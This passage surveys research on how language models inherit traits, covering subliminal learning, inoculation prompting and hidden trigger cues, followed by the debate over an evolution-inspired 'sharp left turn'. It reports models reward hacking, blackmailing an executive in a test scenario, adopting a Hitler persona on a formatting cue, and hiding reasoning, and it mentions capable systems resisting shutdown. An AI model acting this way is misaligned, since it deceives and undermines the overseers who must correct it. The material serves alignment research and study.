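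Training on the programs without the traces would test the explanation more directly. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable, but did not do it. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They thought the effect was almost certainly not why the leading models of the time hacked.

### Preferences carried by numbers

In the coding experiment, a reader could at least find mentions of tests in the traces. Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt to instruct a teacher model to love cats, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discarded any response that contained anything else. They trained a student model on the remaining sequences without the teacher's prompt, and afterwards it named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

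Researchers already knew that students pick up some of their teachers' traits from text the teachers write, which *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) called passive inheritance. But here the text seems unrelated to the trait. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references to the trait, according to Scientific American. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

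Cloud and colleagues also proposed a mathematical theory of the effect. According to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, the theory depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A small example, though not the theorem, shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose a network's score for a certain number is w₁ + w₂ and its score for "cat" is w₁. The teacher starts with both weights at 0, and training it to prefer cats raises w₁ to 0.4. Two students learn to match only the teacher's score for the number.

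| | w₁ | w₂ | Score for the number | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Student with the teacher's starting weights, before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same student, after | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Student with other starting weights, before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The same student, after | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Gradient descent changes both weights equally because they have the same slope. The student that started where the teacher did acquires half of the preference for cats without training on any data about cats. The other student's score for "cat" falls because training had to lower its score for the number.

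Transfer is most consistent between models that share starting weights, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), but Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that it can also occur between different models if the teacher answers a wide range of questions.

*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* tested the role of starting weights more directly, using five versions of a 410-million-weight model that had the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training data. The trait was a tendency to write about entertainment, and each teacher's data consisted of choices between ready-made answers to ordinary questions. Students did not learn reliably better from a teacher with the same starting weights than from one with different starting weights. Two of the five versions could both teach and learn the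 trait, while the others mostly could not. The effect, averaged over all versions, peaked at 4,000 training steps and then weakened.

### How fragile subliminal learning is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiments with 10,000 number sequences for each student. They found that the effect depends on a cheap training method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each matrix of original weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction to it:

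W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared dimension (the rank) and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. When the teacher's prompt favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1 per cent of its answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

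The student's own system prompt also mattered. The table shows how often rank-32 students mentioned wolves when tested with the same prompt they were trained with or a different one.

| Prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

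In each column, the student trained with the same prompt has the highest figure. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues removed most of the effect by switching off the LoRA correction only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt.

Subliminal learning may not be entirely an artifact. Cloud and colleagues found more consistent transfer through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not disclose its training method. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. They conclude that the effect relies on structure in the weights that is unrelated to meaning.

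In subliminal learning, the student trains on the content of the teacher's text, without a score, yet nobody who reads that text can find the trait the student picks up from it. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to the few points in a sequence where the teacher and student would choose different numbers. When they left those numbers out of training, the effect disappeared.

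### Traits that cross between model families

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) mostly ruled out subliminal learning by choosing teachers and students from different model families. Each student trained once on a teacher's responses to about 20,000 varied prompts. One test placed the model in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive over an affair. Another measured how often it denied documented facts about subjects the Chinese government censors.

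| | Blackmail | Denial of facts about China |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 100% | about 44% |
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Student after deletion of related examples | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Student after training with another model's answers on related prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

Deleting the 844 role-play prompts did not reduce the blackmail rate, which was 25.8 per cent without the deletion. Replacing the teacher's answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmailed did reduce it. In the China test, a filter found only four sensitive examples among the 20,000, so the denials must have come from the teacher's other responses, possibly including those on general politics. Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. The student's denial rate fell to about 5 per cent when an honest model answered them, but rose to 48 per cent when the original teacher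 did.

Blackmail, however, did not pass to a Qwen student. Expressions of despair passed from Gemma to Qwen despite filtering, but they were much milder, averaging 0.68 in intensity on a scale from 0 to 10. A stricter filter that removed twice as many examples lowered this average only to 0.63.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Azarbal and colleagues generated the training text with a prompt that encouraged hacking, then removed the prompt before training. Inoculation prompting does the reverse, adding a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted trait and removing that prompt afterwards.

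In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote every answer in a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when trained on these answers. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example, the model almost never used Spanish in later tests without that prompt, but it still often wrote in capitals.

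| Method | Prompt that produced the text | Prompt in training | Behaviour without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Asks for the trait | None | Trait appears |
| Azarbal and colleagues' experiment | Encourages hacking | None | More hacking in GPT-4o-mini, even with all hacks removed |
| Azarbal and colleagues' control | Encourages hacking | Encourages hacking | Less hacking |
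| Inoculation prompting | Usually none | Asks for the trait | Trait mostly absent |

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. Suppose a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.95 under one that asks for Spanish. If we treat the whole answer as a single choice, a step of size 1 raises its logit by 0.99 in the first case and by only 0.05 in the second. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much the prompt already accounts for as

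log p(y | x, prompt that asks for the trait) − log p(y | x, neutral prompt)

which is log 95, or about 4.6, in this example. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same kind of difference as a reward, to train a behaviour into the weights. In inoculation, a large difference means that the weights have little left to learn.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the wider misbehavior on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow habits. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the code's flaws did not have this effect, so the prompt has to describe the trait.

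A developer can partly predict the result by trying the prompt on the model before training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training also suppress it more strongly afterwards. If a prompt brought out more of the trait than the training data contained, training could push the trait below its starting level. But some traits are hard to bring out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to produce emergent misalignment often failed, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests before training.

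Inoculation can also weaken traits that a developer wants to keep. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn capital letters less well, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the model trained on the text of the prompts as well as the responses.

### A trait that stays tied to its cue

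An inoculated model resembles Waddington's flies before the fourteenth generation, when they developed broken veins only after heat. Inoculation always supplies the cue during training, unlike context distillation, so the model is under little pressure to show the trait without it. Ku and colleagues' networks kept relying on perfectly reliable labels for a similar reason.

But other prompts can act as the cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 answers followed an unusual formatting instruction. When a later question used the same formatting, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

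Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten inoculated models gave the name in at most 1 per cent of answers without that prompt, but the rate was close to 100 per cent with it. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", led models to give the name at substantial rates, and the results varied greatly between training runs. Another inoculation prompt worked much better, suppressing the name in every run unless the test prompt was very similar to it.

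Training a model on its own responses rather than another model's reduced misalignment in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 6,000 trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers and a prompt that asked for them. When the test included the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B.

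Diluting bad examples with good ones can also create hidden cues that standard tests miss. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in standard tests. When it was asked to answer in the form of Python code, the rate was 22.3 per cent.

Using an invented word as the cue doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that such a cue raised a model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and that prompts that negated the word often still produced misaligned behaviour.

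Researchers have begun trying to predict which prompts will bring a trait back, and to reduce their number. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring a trait back if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the trait's return better than similarity of wording or meaning, but the evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in one family of models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds neutral, unrelated and negated prompts to the clean training examples so that the model also learns when not to show the trait, and claims that this narrows the range of triggers.

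### Inheritance between generations of models

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that dispositions may pass from one generation of models to the next without anyone choosing this, and calls the effect direct inertia. Companies run a current model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning traces that succeed, and probably include some in the training data for later models. If those traces also express the model's values, the next model may learn the values along with the reasoning.

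Like the rounds of STaR, this resembles Baldwin's social heredity more than bodily inheritance, although training then writes the trait into the new model's weights.

Forethought considers the objection that developers choose most traces because they led to correct answers, not because they express any values. Developers may also choose some examples to teach values, but those are probably few, well documented and easy to replace. On this view, values would pass between generations only when someone decided they should.

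Forethought replies that filtering traces for success doesn't remove everything else in them. It cites experiments in which a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them. It also appeals to the persona selection model, the idea that training a model to give a certain response teaches it to be the kind of character that would respond that way. Reasoning traces from an earlier model would then teach the new one to resemble that model in general. Text that people write online about a model could have a similar effect, though Forethought expects later training to weaken it.

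The experiments support part of this reply. Azarbal and colleagues filtered out every hack, but training on the remaining data still left a tendency to hack, and Conmy found traits that passed between model families. But neither study followed a company's models through successive generations, where developers add much more training of other kinds. Subliminal transfer is also less likely if the new model starts from different weights, so the readable content of the traces is then the more plausible route.

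Conmy's results also support part of the objection, because replacing answers worked where deletion had failed. However, he knew which trait to look for and had a model without it to supply better answers. Forethought similarly expects that developers can correct narrow, easily noticed behaviours, but thinks more abstract attitudes and goals could be hard to change quickly from one generation to the next.

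## The dispute over evolution as a guide to sudden change in AI

If models can pick up dispositions in ways that developers don't expect, it matters whether their abilities could also change suddenly. Some AI safety researchers think human evolution shows that they could. Humans pulled ahead of other animals very quickly by evolutionary standards, and they now use their abilities for purposes that natural selection never favoured. Others reply that this jump happened because animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, and that AI training does not have this weakness.

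### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls the predicted jump a "sharp left turn". He expects an AI system to start working well at some point in fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering. It probably won't need specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expects that, at the same time, its alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) will fail to carry over to the new situations.

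His main evidence is human evolution. Selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but the apes evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than the goal of having descendants. When humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

Soares attributes the difference between abilities and goals to how each is learned. A system learns the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, so training keeps pushing it towards general competence. He sees no equally strong force pushing its goals towards its developers' goals. Greater competence also gives a system reasons to resist being shut down, whatever its goals are.

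### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that the human jump happened but denies that it says anything about AI. His argument has six steps:

1. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies.
2. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and selection changes them slowly.
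3. Humans began to pass on part of what they learned through culture, so learning could accumulate.
4. Brains learn far faster than genes change, so progress sped up enormously, even though brains themselves had improved only gradually.
5. AI training already keeps what it learns. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting each after a single step of selection.
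6. The cause of the human jump is therefore missing from AI development, so the jump is no reason to expect another.

Pope doesn't mention Baldwin or Lamarck, but the animals he describes follow a Baldwinian rule, and his account of culture resembles Baldwin's social heredity. He compares culture to distillation.

Pope argues that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Existing two-level methods are far from this. MAML, the meta-learning method described earlier, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same results with almost no inner loop.

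Developers often train a new model from scratch, which might seem to waste what earlier models learned. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, for example, all the earlier models together used only

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … ≈ 11 per cent

of the new model's computation, so even perfect reuse would save little. This assumes that the computation spent on a model is a good measure of what its successor could inherit from it.

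### Testing the estimate

Pope estimates how much faster culture is than genetic evolution. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second for a generation of 20 years:

2 × 631 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion updates

He puts this at about 1.2 billion. If culture keeps 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn, it gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation, while evolution makes one. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times faster.

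The comparison counts a generation of evolution as one update, worth no more than one update in a single brain. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more. But selection acts on many genes across a whole population at once, so one generation could be worth many brain updates. The table shows how much faster culture would be under different assumptions.

| Share of learning that culture keeps | If a generation of evolution is worth 1 brain update | If it is worth 1,000 |
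|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times | 126 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 13 times | 0.013 times |

Culture therefore comes out ahead under a wide range of assumptions, but the figure of 100,000 is little more than a guess. The share that culture keeps is especially uncertain, because people spend much of their lives learning what earlier generations already knew, which adds nothing to the total.

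The timing of human history is harder to explain. Taken literally, the estimate implies that one generation of culture achieves what evolution does in 126,000 generations, or about 2.5 million years. Yet human ancestors made stone tools for roughly that long before farming began about 12,000 years ago. Either early culture kept far less than 1 part in 10,000, or rapid progress needed more than a way to pass knowledge on.

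### Kulveit on inheritance before human culture

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that animals lost so much between generations. Parents of many species pass on information or resources without changing their genes. Young animals imitate adults, mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in some areas of the monkey's cortex, and he thinks they could carry a lot of information from parent to child.

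It would be surprising if such channels already existed and using them offered a huge benefit, yet evolution had not used them. Kulveit suggests that passing on more knowledge may have become worthwhile only after some other change. One candidate is cultural evolution itself, in which ideas compete and spread through many brains at once. That process may have led to discoveries such as fire, language and trade.

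Kulveit illustrates the difference with an imaginary 128-bit spell that gives anyone who repeats it a 50 per cent advantage in fitness. Animals could have ample capacity to pass it on and still gain nothing until one of them stumbled on it. Sudden jumps would be more likely under a history like that than under Pope's account. Pope's conclusion depends on understanding why the human jump happened, and Kulveit thinks nobody understands that well enough.

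Another commenter objected that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of invention that can cause a sudden change. The evidence from mirror neurons is also weaker than it may seem, because a neuron's response to an action doesn't show how much the animal learns by watching. Pope may therefore be right that most animals lose nearly everything they learn, but Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's claim that better transmission fully explains the human jump.

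### Mowshowitz on AI's own version of culture

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI could still go through its own version of the change that culture brought about. Pope named two ways AI progress might suddenly speed up. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. Mowshowitz compares the first to humans working out how to teach one another and the second to humans preparing lessons for their children. If many copies of an AI could do research at human level but much faster, he sees no reason progress couldn't speed up by orders of magnitude.

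Mowshowitz also asks why the inner learner would need billions of times more power than the outer process, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. Pope replies that his conditions cover only a repeat of the human mechanism, and that misalignment could arise in other ways. He considers AI research only slightly similar to human culture, and the search for new data moderately similar. He distinguishes a fast rise in ability from a sharp left turn, in which a system's alignment breaks down as it suddenly becomes more general.

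Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about how strongly human history supports the idea of a sharp left turn in AI. Mowshowitz imagines a history in which human abilities grew steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that such a history would surely have made a sharp left turn seem less likely, so the actual history must make it more likely. Pope thinks the imagined history is close to impossible, so we learn almost nothing from ruling it out.

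Bayes' rule shows what their disagreement depends on. Let G be the claim that learning systems have a general tendency to make such jumps. Then

odds of G after seeing the human jump = odds before × P(jump | G) / P(jump | not G)

Suppose someone gives G a 20 per cent chance and thinks that a human jump would be certain given G. The table shows how much the human jump should change this person's view.

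| Chance of a human jump without G | Chance of G after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 95% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |

Pope's position is close to the first row, because he thinks culture would have caused the jump anyway. Mowshowitz agrees that evolution would be no evidence if its course were sufficiently inevitable, but he doesn't think it was. Kulveit's doubts about the cause also count against a figure as high as 95 per cent. So "no evidence" is too strong unless Pope's explanation is nearly certain, though the human jump may still be only weak evidence.

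### Byrnes on learning without new data

Steven Byrnes, in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, proposed another route to rapid change, which he calls autonomous learning. If a group of mathematicians spends a month in a locked building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics without any new data. AlphaZero improved in a similar way by playing against itself. Byrnes argued that language models could adapt within their context but had no comparable way to keep improving their weights. He thought that if someone made such learning work reliably, progress might be as abrupt as AlphaZero's, which took days.

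Pope answered that autonomous learning requires a system to judge its own outputs better than it produces them. It can then generate many attempts and train on the best, until its judgement is no longer good enough to help. Games and mathematics suit this method because checking a result is easier than finding it. Similarly, Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had to recognise the good network when they found it.

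Byrnes was describing the models of 2023. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since given language models part of what he thought they lacked, though researchers still disagree about how far it takes them beyond their starting abilities. Byrnes later argued that Pope had underestimated human judgement, which can improve through thought alone. Mathematicians developed their subject without software to check their proofs, and people also make judgements in fields such as law and philosophy, where no such check exists.

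Byrnes also tried applying the evolutionary comparison to the whole AI industry. Each training run would then be a lifetime, and the outer process would be the industry's habit of copying whatever does best on benchmarks. Pope replied that no developer is likely to suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its predecessors. Byrnes pointed out that a better algorithm could cause a jump without such an increase. Pope agreed that jumps from other sources were more likely, but maintained that human evolution provides no evidence for them.

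### Reasoning traces as lifetimes

In a discussion of Pope's post on the forum LessWrong, one user later revived the comparison, suggesting that a model working through a hard problem at great length comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions. The reasoning is a powerful inner process that runs for a long time, and training is a much weaker outer process that changes the weights only afterwards.

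Another user gave two main reasons why a trace differs from an animal's life. Training can update the weights on what the trace contains, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The weights also keep what the model learned earlier from one trace to the next, including a representation of human values that later training can use.

The comparison also depends on whether a lifetime corresponds to one trace or to all the traces in training. In the table, a lifetime is one trace of 10,000 tokens and the training method is GRPO.

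| | Animal under natural selection | Model writing a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Inner steps in one lifetime | About 1.26 billion, by Pope's estimate | 10,000 |
| What the outer process uses | Survival and reproduction | A reward and the text of the trace |
| What the next lifetime starts with | Genes, without the parent's memories | Weights that training has adjusted using earlier traces |

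The first row is only a rough comparison, because a token isn't equivalent to a brain update. Still, a trace would have to be more than 100,000 times longer to match Pope's figure. A developer may sample thousands of traces before each update, but those traces don't build on one another as the moments of a single life do.

An evolution strategy would be closer to natural selection than GRPO is, because it uses only scores. With GRPO, the text of a trace affects the weights even when the reward depends only on the answer.

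Developers may choose to keep reasoning traces out of the reward, because penalising what a model writes could teach it to hide its reasoning, but they don't always succeed. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. When a developer does keep traces out of the reward, Pope's third condition, an unsupervised inner process, holds to some extent by choice.

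The second user therefore seems right that a reasoning trace is a poor match for an animal's life. A trace doesn't reproduce the mechanism Pope described, but a model could still gain new abilities or form unwanted plans through long reasoning.

### Whether keeping what is learned prevents a jump

To see what Pope's argument does support, suppose two systems each learn 1 unit per episode. One keeps everything it learns, while the other keeps only 1 per cent of what it learns in the first 1,000 episodes and everything after that.

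| | Total after 1,000 episodes | Gain per episode before | Gain per episode after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything from the start | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts to keep everything after 1,000 episodes | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second system suddenly starts to progress 100 times as fast, while the first never speeds up. If the human jump came from a change like this, a system that has always kept what it learns can't make the same jump.

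But language models normally lose whatever they work out in their context. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat where the model no longer has that information. If developers began training models on everything the models worked out in use, they would open a channel for passing on knowledge, somewhat like human culture. The self-distillation experiments described earlier show that a model's weights can absorb much of what it learns from its context. They don't show how much useful knowledge today's systems lose, which would determine the size of any jump in capability.

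Training can also produce sudden improvement without such a channel. Tiwari and colleagues' path-finding model and Qu's small models barely improved until training had a few successes to reinforce, even though it kept its changes to the weights throughout. So Pope's argument makes one cause of a sudden jump less likely in AI, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth.

### Whether it makes each change faster

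By Pope's estimate, keeping even a small part of what fast learners discover can be much quicker than relying on slow selection. This advantage depends on brains learning far faster than genes evolve. In language model training, the outer process is usually gradient descent, which is already fast. Reasoning or search adds speed only if it finds something that ordinary gradient steps would have taken longer to reach and the model can then learn it.

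Both depend on the method and the task, and Lamarckian programs were not always faster than Baldwinian ones. We can't predict from human evolution how a new training method will compare. The speed-up that Mowshowitz expects also comes largely from running many fast copies of an AI researcher, and it could happen even if none of the copies stored what it learned in its weights.

### Whether it makes change easier to foresee

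Pope expects that developers could still run experiments if AI progressed quickly by either of his two routes. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and predicts that no advance will make any of the techniques useless. Developers could test this by picking one technique and one advance at random and measuring whether the technique still works after the advance. Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which may need redesigning for each new type of network.

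Mowshowitz objects that such tests involve systems of roughly similar ability, while the sharp left turn is a prediction about much more capable ones. He says success with today's models is some evidence that the techniques are robust, but developers can't simply assume the techniques will still work on future models, because that is the main question.

Pope also argues that developers have more control than evolution does. In another debate, he wrote that optimisation with access to a system's inner workings controls it better than optimisation from outside, even if nobody understands how the system works. This is plausible, since gradient descent can calculate how each weight affects the loss. But controlling the trained behaviour doesn't let developers foresee everything else that will change. Pope himself considers AI systems that refine their own training data the riskier of his two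 routes, because many rounds of training models on other models' outputs could have effects that are hard to predict.

Human culture doesn't suggest that retained learning is easy to predict either. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who chose all of humanity's basic drives 100,000 years ago so that people would leave as many descendants as possible. If she came back today, she would find people taking contraceptives and spending their days on video games. She knew every drive in detail, but she didn't know the new ways people would invent to satisfy them. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and he prefers this story because Ev's position is closer to a developer's.

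Results from training experiments are more mixed. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and AlphaZero learned chess concepts in a similar order in two separate runs. But models have also acquired dispositions that developers had tried to filter out of the training data. Developers can sometimes forecast a change they know to measure, but nothing in human evolution suggests that keeping what a model learns will show them which other changes to look for.
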